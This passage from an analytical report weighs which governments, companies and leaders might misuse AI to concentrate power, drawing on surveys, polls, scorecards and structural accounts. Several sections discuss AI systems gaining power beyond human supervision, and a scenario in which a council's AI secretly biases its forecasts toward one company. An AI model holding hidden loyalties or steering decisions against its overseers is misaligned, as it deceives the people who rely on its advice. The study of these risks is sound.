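The location of computing power supports much of the case. Cai and Guan count 4,438 data centres in the United States, about 369 in China and 260 in all of Africa. These totals are a crude measure, since one giant campus can have more AI chips than hundreds of small buildings. In 2025, Oxford University researchers studied a more relevant category, data centres with specialised AI chips that outside customers can use, and found them in only 32 countries. The New York Times reported from their data that American companies operated 87 such sites worldwide, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. American companies lead clearly, but a ranking by dependence should still include Chinese companies, in second place.

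Export controls are the clearest case of exclusion. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have exempted about 18 close partners from limits on advanced AI chips and capped sales to most other countries, including India and Brazil. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies would have had to comply. The rule never had much effect, but it showed that American restrictions could apply to democracies too.

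American export controls are damaging China. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of chips and computing power the company's most severe problem, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says export controls and American industrial policy together aim to "push China back as far as possible", so Chinese officials are right to see a policy of containment. But they leave out limited capital, which Brookings blames alongside export controls for China's gap with American AI. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025.

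Open models are the best argument against the idea that nobody can refuse American AI, because a developer can't withdraw a model once a government has downloaded it. Cai and Guan explain why this helps less than it might seem to. Most "open" models come without their training data, which makes them hard to audit. Meta's Llama licence restricts companies with more than 700 million monthly users, while DeepSeek's allows almost any use. Running a large model also takes chips and engineers, so a poor country that downloads a Chinese model may end up running it on Huawei's cloud.

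In *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, an article for The Diplomat, Cronin and Lai of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, fear that China is trying to export its entire AI ecosystem, from chips to cloud services. Critics of American hegemony should take this seriously, because by their own standard a Chinese company becomes more dangerous as it becomes harder to replace.

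### Surveillance exports and the party's own use of AI

The evidence on surveillance exports points more towards China. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Martin Beraja and three other economists reported in 2023 that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy such technology from China, above all in years of unrest. They found no similar pattern in purchases of American AI. The purchases from China coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but the technology may not have caused the decline, since a government already becoming more repressive has more reason to buy cameras.

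Governments that import surveillance technology deserve much of the blame for its misuse. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Whatever Huawei's role, the alleged spying served African politicians. In 2023 the Institute of Development Studies, working with African researchers, estimated that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia together spend over $1 billion a year on surveillance technology from American, Chinese, European and Israeli companies.

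Activists in other countries also worry about their own governments. India's Internet Freedom Foundation has campaigned against police use of facial recognition, and learned in 2022 that Delhi's police treated a similarity score of 80% as a positive match. That year, a judge in Buenos Aires ruled the city's facial recognition system unconstitutional after evidence emerged that officials had looked up people who weren't wanted for any crime.

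Chinese official texts don't discuss governments using AI against their own citizens. With good reason, the Foreign Ministry calls American surveillance indiscriminate and cites the monitoring of Angela Merkel, but it doesn't discuss surveillance by China. The ministry's 2025 action plan urges the public sector to lead in using AI and gives healthcare, education and transport as examples, but not policing. Qing Yuan's essay attributes misuse of AI only to criminals and unnamed foreign countries. However, MERICS, a German research institute, notes that Chinese AI companies have come under scrutiny for their part in state surveillance projects.

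The omission matters because the standard of refusal also applies within countries. A Uyghur in Xinjiang can't opt out of the party's cameras, while Indian ministries can look for another cloud provider, at a price. Chinese companies also have little choice, because rules from 2023 require them to register many public generative AI services with the government. Lawfare describes registration as a condition of survival that shapes what the systems may output. Countries that adopt Chinese models to escape American control may therefore import some of the party's censorship, though they can try to train it out of open models.

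## Expert surveys and numerical scorecards

No published survey appears to rank governments, companies or leaders by how likely they are to misuse AI for power. A good one could show how many informed people agree with the rankings discussed so far, most of which come from individual authors or institutions. Researchers and pollsters have asked related questions, such as who will gain power from AI and whom people trust to regulate it. The answers are decent evidence of who people expect to have access to AI and whether they think checks will work, but poor evidence of anyone's intent.

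### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts how AI would change the balance of power by 2035. It emailed its own members and those of the Council of Councils, a worldwide network of foreign-policy institutes. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. It gives no response rate, so it's hard to know how much the people who answered differ from those who didn't.

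Among respondents who gave personal details, 84% were in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science. Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East, and South and Southeast Asia each accounted for less than 1%, so the survey includes almost no one from the regions whose writers worry most about American power. The results mostly show what members of the American foreign-policy establishment expect.

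Respondents to CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* moved two sliders. The first showed how widely they expected the ability to build frontier AI to spread, from two or three actors to dozens. The second covered international governance and ran from common, enforced rules to a separate framework for each major country. The questionnaire names the four worlds that result.

| | Coherent governance | Fragmented governance |
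|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated AI** | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| **Widely spread AI** | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

Contested Hegemony should most worry people who fear a power grab, because a few actors would have frontier AI with no common rules to restrain them. In the survey, 46% expected concentrated AI and more than 80% expected fragmented governance, so at least 26% (46 + 80 − 100) must have expected both. By the same arithmetic, at least 34% expected Fragmented Multipolarity.

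The 54% majority expecting AI to be widely spread depends on the oldest respondents. Only 32% of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. About 57% of the two younger groups combined expected concentration. Brandt and Segal suggest that the experts may disagree about whether frontier AI will keep needing more data and computing power. Foreign-policy experience does little to help answer that question, so respondents' split over concentration deserves less weight than their views on governments.

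### Whom the CFR's experts expect to gain power

*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that three-quarters of respondents expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states because of AI. Nearly 70% thought AI companies would gain the most. That answer combined frontier labs with all large technology firms, and the question was about gains in leverage, but Brandt and Segal treat the result as a prediction that frontier AI labs will be the most powerful nonstate actors. The other named choices were armed groups, criminal networks, and civil society, so companies were always likely to come first. Respondents were not asked whether an AI company would become more powerful than the American or Chinese government.

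Only 5% of respondents thought domestic institutions such as courts and regulators would keep pace with AI. Brandt and Segal list the main concerns as job losses, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the officials meant to oversee them. This list is less informative than it sounds because CFR offered only four named answers, and the only one left out was courts that can't deal with harm from AI. Brandt and Segal don't give percentages for any of the four.

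The wording of those answers also makes it hard to compare actors. The regulatory capture answer names frontier AI firms, but the backsliding answer names only surveillance and disinformation, which could come from a president, a ruling party or a foreign government. The question was where slow institutions were most likely to cause social or political instability, so someone who thought a president would use AI to take permanent control, but that most citizens would quietly accept it, might reasonably have chosen job losses.

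The same problem affects a question in which respondents ranked the four worlds by stability. CFR defined stability as a low risk of great-power conflict, crisis and disruption. A world of permanent dictatorships could score well on that definition, although it is the outcome Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear most.

More than 60% of respondents said that nationalising a leading AI lab would concentrate AI capabilities. That question was the closest in the survey to the scenarios in which a head of state takes over an AI project, but CFR didn't ask what the government would do with the lab. It also didn't ask which actor was most likely to misuse AI to gain or keep power.

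### Other expert panels

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11% if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to prevent it. When they chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Catastrophic harm included financial losses of more than $100 billion, so the 18% isn't an estimate of the chance of a dictatorship.

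This study rated types of actor on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for addressing it, not on how likely they were to misuse AI. The experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", a category that combines governments with regulators and standards bodies. Governments appear in that category mainly as protectors, and there is no separate category for a government that abuses AI. The definition of responsibility included how far an actor causes the harm, but each expert gave a single rating that also covered the actor's duty and ability to help. A high rating could therefore mean that an expert blamed the actor for the harm or thought only that actor could fix it.

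The choice of experts probably raised the estimates. Some respondents nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. Experts judged a risk's severity only if they claimed relevant knowledge of it, and people who choose to study a danger tend to think it is serious. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Geography may also have affected the estimates, since 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

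*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), supported by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed more than 100 national-security practitioners. Most put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they considered acceptable. Such practitioners know a lot about foreign adversaries, but many have spent their careers serving their own government, which makes them a doubtful source on whether it would abuse AI.

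Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a forecast from May and June 2026 of how many of the world's ten largest economies will count as authoritarian in 2040 on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. This clear definition makes the forecast easier to check later. China and Russia count as authoritarian now, and the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. But if AI progressed rapidly, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada) would join them, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

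If all eight countries were equally likely to become authoritarian and their fates were independent, a 25% chance of two or more would mean about a 12% chance for each. The same assumptions give about a 6% chance of three or more, close to the panel's 5%. These estimates make democratic collapse a serious risk in a world of rapid progress, but they don't identify which country is most at risk or whether a president, an army or a company would be responsible.

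### Trust in governments around the world

Public polls reach far more people and countries. The Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), and also surveyed Americans. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that in the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* gives a figure of 55% for people's own country, ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India.

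Trust in China to regulate AI varies enormously by nationality. Only 7% of Japanese adults and 13% of Americans trusted it to do so, while in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted it than distrusted it. This variation weakens the support that China's last place seems to give writers who rank the Chinese Communist Party first among threats.

At least six in ten people in Nigeria, India and Kenya also trusted the United States. This contrasts with the view of scholars who see American technology companies as a danger to those countries. The scholars could still be right, because people may trust American regulation without knowing how much their hospitals and banks depend on American suppliers. But critics of American power do not necessarily speak for public opinion in the global South. Many Kenyans seem to trust both powers, which a ranking of likely misusers would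 not show.

The answers may also reflect people's general opinion of a country. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China on AI, compared with 21% of those aged 50 or over.

The word "effectively" is also ambiguous. A person who feared the Chinese government might still think it was very good at making AI companies obey. Another might distrust the US government because its officials seem incompetent, without expecting them to misuse AI. A researcher couldn't infer from either answer how likely the government was to misuse AI.

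### Whether Americans fear companies or the government

Americans' answers depend heavily on which party holds the White House. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in February 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between those dates. Opinions of AI companies moved in the same directions, but by smaller amounts.

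| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The government, among Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| The government, among Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| AI companies, among Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| AI companies, among Republicans | 60% | 53% |

Overall, 67% of Americans told Pew in 2026 that they lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. These figures don't show that Americans fear the government more, because the government question was about a regulator that might fail to act, while the company question was about misconduct.

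In June 2026, Fox News came closer to a direct comparison when it asked 1,002 registered voters whether big technology companies or big government posed the greater threat to the country's future. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% chose technology companies and 47% chose the government. With a sample of that size, the margin of error on the gap is about six points, so the five-point lead could be chance. The change since 2019, when 58% chose government and 35% chose technology companies, is much too large to be chance. The question didn't mention AI, though, so voters might have been thinking about social media, taxes or data centres.

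Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. It also found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. *AI 2027* implies the opposite order, treating AI with its own aims as the greater danger. But the "humans" in the poll question could be terrorists, criminals, chief executives or presidents, so the result doesn't rank any of them.

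A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May 2026 provides the most direct polling evidence on perceived intent. Large majorities thought AI companies encourage people to use AI partly to give themselves more power, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. "Power" could mean anything from market share to control of a state, and respondents have no special knowledge of what executives want. Still, the result shows that suspicion of AI companies' motives extends well beyond academics and activists.

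American voters seem less preoccupied with China than national-security strategists are. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which slightly fewer than half of respondents thought it was very or extremely important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control. Pew's figures suggest that many Americans distrust China without wanting a race. The AP poll also found that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, so many people want the government to control AI even though they dislike how its leader is handling it.

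### What a numerical scorecard measures

A scorecard can rate named actors by multiplying each one's likelihood of having a major influence on AI by the magnitude of that influence, on a scale up to 5. The figures below only illustrate the method and aren't evidence about the actors.

| Actor | Likelihood | Magnitude | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Chinese state | 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 |
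| Nvidia | 0.90 | 5 | 4.50 |
| OpenAI | 0.90 | 4 | 3.60 |

These scores measure expected influence, not expected misuse. The US government's score of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that it is almost certain to attempt a power grab. A single likelihood also combines an actor's willingness with its capability. Nvidia scores highly because so much AI runs on its chips, but a chipmaker can shape the whole industry without wanting to control a government.

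The decimals also make the method look more precise than it is. The likelihoods of these four actors differ by only 0.05, which can change a score by at most 0.25, while a single point of magnitude changes it by at least 0.9. The differences between their scores therefore come almost entirely from magnitude, and whether an actor gets a 4 or a 5 is a matter of judgement. As with the made-up scores for an autocracy, a president and a company leader, changing one number could change the order.

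Separating willingness from capability could also change the ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia had a 1% chance of misusing its power and OpenAI a 3% chance. With the same magnitudes, Nvidia would score 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 and OpenAI 0.03 × 4 = 0.12, so OpenAI would move ahead. The tie between the US government and the Chinese state would also break unless both were equally willing to misuse AI, and Amodei and his critics disagree about whether they are.

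## Accounts that blame structures and rank no one

Scoring actors on their willingness to misuse AI makes sense only if a different person in the same position would behave differently. Some writers doubt this. They trace power concentration to incentives and institutions, and expect much the same result whether the people in charge are ruthless or kind. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, similarly describes the gradual loss of human control as an unintentional process involving many agents and no single culprit.

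### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to function, so they can't neglect people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, the dependence would end. People would also have less power to steer these systems, since a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

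Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for over a century. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards AI even if managers would rather keep their staff. AI is easy to copy, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for people but not for AI. When workers expect machines to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, which makes the machines more necessary. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities.

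States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines could keep holding elections but would have much less reason to care about its citizens.

The argument about culture is the most speculative of the three. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI could create and spread ideas without that limit. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behaviour in other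 companies' models. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another, but people did much of the spreading, and the pattern did little harm.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to correct another can shift the problem to the other system. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their spending power but come to depend on a state that no longer relies on them.

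An invented example shows how competition could defeat good intentions. Two companies start at the same size. One automates everything and grows by 20% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 5%. After 20 years, the first is about 38 times its original size (1.2²⁰) and the second about 2.7 times (1.05²⁰), so the cautious company has about 6% of their combined business. Nobody in this example wants power. Putting a more cautious executive in charge of the first company would mainly have helped a third company that automated everything. But if automation raised growth only from 5% to 6%, the cautious company would still have about 45% after 20 years. The argument depends heavily on how much caution slows growth.

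It also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The advances of 2026 show no sign of an interruption, but they don't prove that AI will eventually do nearly all the work people do now.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and can threaten the powerful through votes or revolt. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its people much less. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

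Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar but stronger effect. An oil state still needs some people to pump the oil and guard the palace, and it has a reason to educate the rest because the oil will run out. AI could do both jobs and won't run out, so the government would have less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers for their children.

Oil states vary more than the word "curse" implies. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each country had a single autocratic ruler and resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they need it to stay in power,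 so even this difference is partly structural. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

Norway did better than either. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and it remains a strong democracy. The usual explanation is that it had honest, capable institutions before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti supports this. It found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

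Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, offered 80,000 Hours a less comforting explanation, that Norway's government may have stayed responsive because it still needed its people's taxes. Norway gets around 30% of its government revenue from oil, compared with about 70% for the Gulf states and 90% for Equatorial Guinea. If AI eventually supplies nearly all government revenue, as Hadshar expects, Norway's experience provides little evidence about whether democracy would survive. There are too few countries like Norway to tell which explanation is right.

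Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would take a rise in this share towards the levels of oil states as a sign that the curse had begun. This measure is useful but ambiguous, because the share would also rise if governments got better at collecting corporate taxes.

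Political scientists still argue about whether oil weakens democracy. Most published studies find that it does, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or a benefit. Economic usefulness also isn't the only source of political rights. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, pointed out that retired and unemployed people can vote in rich democracies. Hadshar replied that most people don't live in democracies, and that she wants a stronger protection than the values of whoever ends up in charge. Pensioners are a good counterexample to the simplest version of the theory, since politicians court them although they don't work, but no democracy has yet had an electorate in which hardly anybody works.

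### Power grabs, wealth and public understanding

80,000 Hours' earlier article, *AI-enabled power grabs*, drew largely on the coup report. Hadshar then wrote the organisation a broader profile of extreme power concentration, which she announced in *New 80k problem profile* as an introduction mainly for newcomers. The profile combines deliberate seizures of power with two slower processes: economic dominance, in which a company or country becomes so rich that existing institutions can't restrain it, and damage to people's ability to understand events and respond to them. Some of that damage could come from deliberate acts, such as propaganda or secrecy, and some could be unplanned, because events move too fast or only a few organisations can afford the best AI advice.

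In the profile's invented story, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. Fear of China leads the US government to combine all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president then proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and a rival control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's AI forecasts that blocking the merger would cause an economic collapse and let China overtake the US, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could openly seize the council, but they don't need to, because their systems already shape every major decision.

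Structural pressures cause much of what happens in this story. The council is created out of fear of China, and the government depends on the companies for tax revenue. But the council's AI secretly favours Apex, and 80,000 Hours leaves open whether anyone ordered that. If an executive did, that person is to blame, and the bias is a secret loyalty of the kind Forethought describes. If the bias came from careless training, the executives might have gained control without plotting to get it.

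Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she and Davidson disagree about how central power grabs are. Davidson takes wealth and public understanding seriously, but Hadshar gives them more weight. She pictures an America that still holds elections, where political parties use biased AI from large technology companies to help choose candidates. Voters who no longer have jobs support whoever promises the best handouts, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment. She expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth, but people who live on handouts can't go on strike.

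The sociologist Michael Mann divides the sources of power into ideological, economic, military and political, which helps to map these routes. AI could shift economic power from workers to owners, whichever companies make the profits, and military power from soldiers to whoever commands the drones. Ideological power could shift to whoever controls the most persuasive systems. In a June 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions. These three kinds of power probably lead to political power, because money, force and influence can all help someone govern. Political power is also the best defence against these shifts, because a government can redistribute wealth and limit armies.

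Today these kinds of power are surprisingly separate. A senior FBI official has political power but may be neither rich nor famous. An AI company could lead in economic and ideological power while a president leads in military and political power, so anyone making a single ranking has to decide how much each kind matters.

### Why these authors don't name a culprit

Forethought also lists positions instead of people, but writers who blame structures worry that even putting a good person in a position won't protect anyone for long, because the incentives remain after that person leaves. Drago and Laine use the Soviet Union as a warning. Marxist theory called for power to be concentrated temporarily in a workers' state that would later wither away. The state didn't wither away, and Stalin used its power for some of the most draconian policies in history. Drago and Laine therefore oppose a single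 national AI project of the kind Aschenbrenner wants, whoever would run it.

Competition can also matter more than anyone's character. Drago and Laine cite an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study of how competition shapes states. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large parts of the population, and power spread out again without rulers having to become kinder. Drago and Laine therefore want inventors to concentrate on AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. They also want better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, because a catastrophe would give governments a reason to centralise control of AI.

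Another reason is political. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that discussion of human power grabs could become polarised, with everyone blaming particular people, and that keeping humanity in control of AI is an easier cause to unite behind. He doesn't think polarisation is inevitable, because people who disagree about individual leaders could still agree that AI should preserve democracy, protect individual rights and respect the US Constitution.

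Hadshar warns in the 80,000 Hours profile that publicity could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which people seize power because they expect others to. She suggests less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". These are good reasons to be careful about publishing a ranking, but they don't imply that all actors are equally dangerous or that a security service shouldn't keep a private list of suspects.

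### The case for ranking anyway

Safeguards have to restrain somebody. Hadshar's own proposals include checking companies' models for secret loyalties and writing contracts that stop either an AI company or the government from gaining too much influence. Restraining companies can make a power grab by officials easier, so anyone deciding how strictly a government should control AI companies needs a view, even an unstated one, on which of the two is more dangerous.

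Actors also differ in how freely they can choose. A company with five rivals close behind may have little choice but to race, while one two years ahead could slow down and still lead. A president whom nobody could remove would have even more freedom at home. Structural pressure therefore explains least about the actors that other authors fear most, those with an overwhelming lead. Hertog (2007), in *Shaping the Saudi state*, found a similar problem in accounts of the Gulf monarchies, some of which explain everything by oil revenue and others by the whims of sheikhs. Hertog instead traces how the role of individual decisions changed as the Saudi state formed.

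Hadshar thinks people willing to seize power may be unusually likely to lack empathy. If she is right, a world with many attempted power grabs would tend to put worse people in charge, and evidence about intent would be useful.

Structural language can also excuse decisions that people could have made differently. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a case in which economic power influenced both governments and culture. That is true, but executives chose to run the industry's campaign. Drago and Laine report that OpenAI, which had set itself up to share its largest profits with the world, was restructuring to remove the limits on what it could keep. Competition for investment may help explain that decision, but OpenAI's leaders still made it. Executives who lobby against regulation also add to the competitive pressure that they then blame for their decisions.

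Structural accounts are better at explaining why so many actors would have the opportunity to gain power than at predicting which of them would take it, and a regulator needs to know both.

### The winners they still expect

These authors all have views about which positions would gain, though none ranks named people. Drago and Laine expect control of AI to rest with the companies that develop it, the states where those companies are based, and the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity. Hadshar names AI companies, chip companies and the governments that host them. She also expects owners of capital to gain at the expense of workers. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned that AI systems themselves will end up with much of the power.

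| Position | Why it would gain | What could reverse the gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Everyone else pays them for work that people used to do | Close competition, or a government takeover |
| Governments that host them | They can tax, regulate or seize the developers | Dependence on the companies for revenue and advice |
| Owners of capital | They can turn money directly into labour | Redistribution, or faster-growing newcomers |
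| Suppliers of chips, robots and electricity | AI can't run or act in the world without them | New suppliers |
| AI systems | They make decisions too quickly for people to supervise | Limits on what AI may own or decide |

The authors disagree most about the owners of capital. Drago and Laine think people who are rich when AI replaces labour will have a permanent advantage, because talented newcomers will no longer be able to beat them. They imagine a future in which someone is powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that capital alone doesn't keep anyone in power when technology changes quickly. For example, English landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

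The landowners are an imperfect precedent, because they lost to other people. If AI makes human entrepreneurs uncompetitive, today's rich may face fewer human challengers, but they could still lose to companies that AI runs with hardly any human direction. In Drago and Laine's model, automation starts with junior staff and moves up the company. In the most speculative stage, some boards replace even the chief executive with AI. The chief executives that a ranking puts first could therefore lose their power soon after they gain it.

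Some of the recommendations also imply a ranking of governments. Drago and Laine want AI to spread widely, but they say in a footnote that they would restrict the AI capabilities of totalitarian states. One idea in the 80,000 Hours profile is to build data centres in democracies other than the United States, so that more actors have the computing power to run AI. This implies that democracies are safer hosts than autocracies, but also that too much American control is a danger.

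## US executive actions since 2025 and whether rankings moved

If incentives and institutions decide who gains power, the choice of president shouldn't matter much. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 partly tests this idea, because he changed federal AI policy within days and has kept changing it. Some observers conclude that the US government, or the companies close to it, should now rank higher on any list of likely misusers. The administration's supporters think the same policies make the world safer by keeping the United States ahead of its adversaries.

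### Orders and plans from 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, which had made developers of the largest models share safety-test results with the government. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the replacement he signed three days later, called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It gave officials 180 days to write a plan for American dominance in AI, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *EO Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Critics saw this as a favour to the industry. The repeal weakened a check on AI companies, but it also left the government knowing less about what they were building, so it didn't obviously make the president more dangerous.

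Trump also created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in practice. Its stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and make the government more productive. Trump told agencies to give DOGE prompt access to their unclassified records. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used AI to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Reuters reported that DOGE was using AI to look for hostility to Trump or Musk in messages at the Environmental Protection Agency, which denied using AI for personnel decisions.

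Critics worried most about the data. Tech Policy Press' *Tech Power and the Crisis of Democracy* warns that Musk could use it against union activists at his companies, business rivals and perhaps personal critics. This is a claim about what his access made possible, not evidence that he did any of it. DOGE is better evidence that the categories in these rankings can overlap. For four months the owner of an AI company also had great influence inside the executive branch, an arrangement much like the alliance between politicians and a leading AI company that Davidson and Wiblin feared. The alliance was fragile, though. Musk left at the end of May and was quarrelling with Trump in public a week later.

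In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 proposals for faster data-centre construction, lighter regulation and exports of American AI to allies. It also encouraged open models and wider access to computing power for researchers, which would make AI capability less concentrated. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. He named diversity, equity and inclusion as the main ideology to exclude. His stated reason was that citizens need reliable answers from the AI their government uses.

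The order on neutrality covers only what the government buys, but the government's suppliers also have other customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, objected that officials could use federal contracts to push developers into changing the political slant of their models' output. A president would then gain some influence over what millions of people read without owning an AI company. Whether that happens depends on how the executive branch defines neutrality, since the order leaves that decision to it.

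In November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project. He told the Energy Department to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training AI and automating research. The administration aimed to speed up discovery, strengthen national security and produce more energy. Critics pointed out that the administration had also proposed deep cuts to federal science budgets. The Manhattan Project comparison recalls Aschenbrenner's central project to build superintelligence, but the Genesis Mission is far more modest because it gives the government better AI for science and leaves the frontier companies in private hands.

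In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on 11 December, Trump took on state governments. He argued that 50 sets of rules burden start-ups, that some states make companies build bias into their models, and that the country is in a race with "adversaries", whom he didn't name. His main example of bias was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false answers. The order has several means of enforcement:

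- A task force in the Justice Department challenges state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists the laws it considers onerous, and states with such laws lose access to some federal broadband money.
- Agencies consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.
- Presidential advisers draft a federal law that would override conflicting state ones.

The draft law must not override state rules on child safety or on a state's own use of AI, but these exceptions don't limit the task force. Congress had already failed to pass a similar ban, and DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that both parties and some governors had criticised such attempts. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which tracks money in politics, thought the order gave the industry basically what it wanted.

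Most state AI laws restrain companies, so overriding them makes companies less accountable and moves decisions from 50 state governments to Washington. Critics of corporate power and critics of presidential power can therefore both cite the December order. Defenders can reply that a national standard passed by Congress would be a better check than a patchwork of state laws, but this is less convincing because Congress had not passed one before the president started attacking the state laws.

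### The Pentagon and Anthropic

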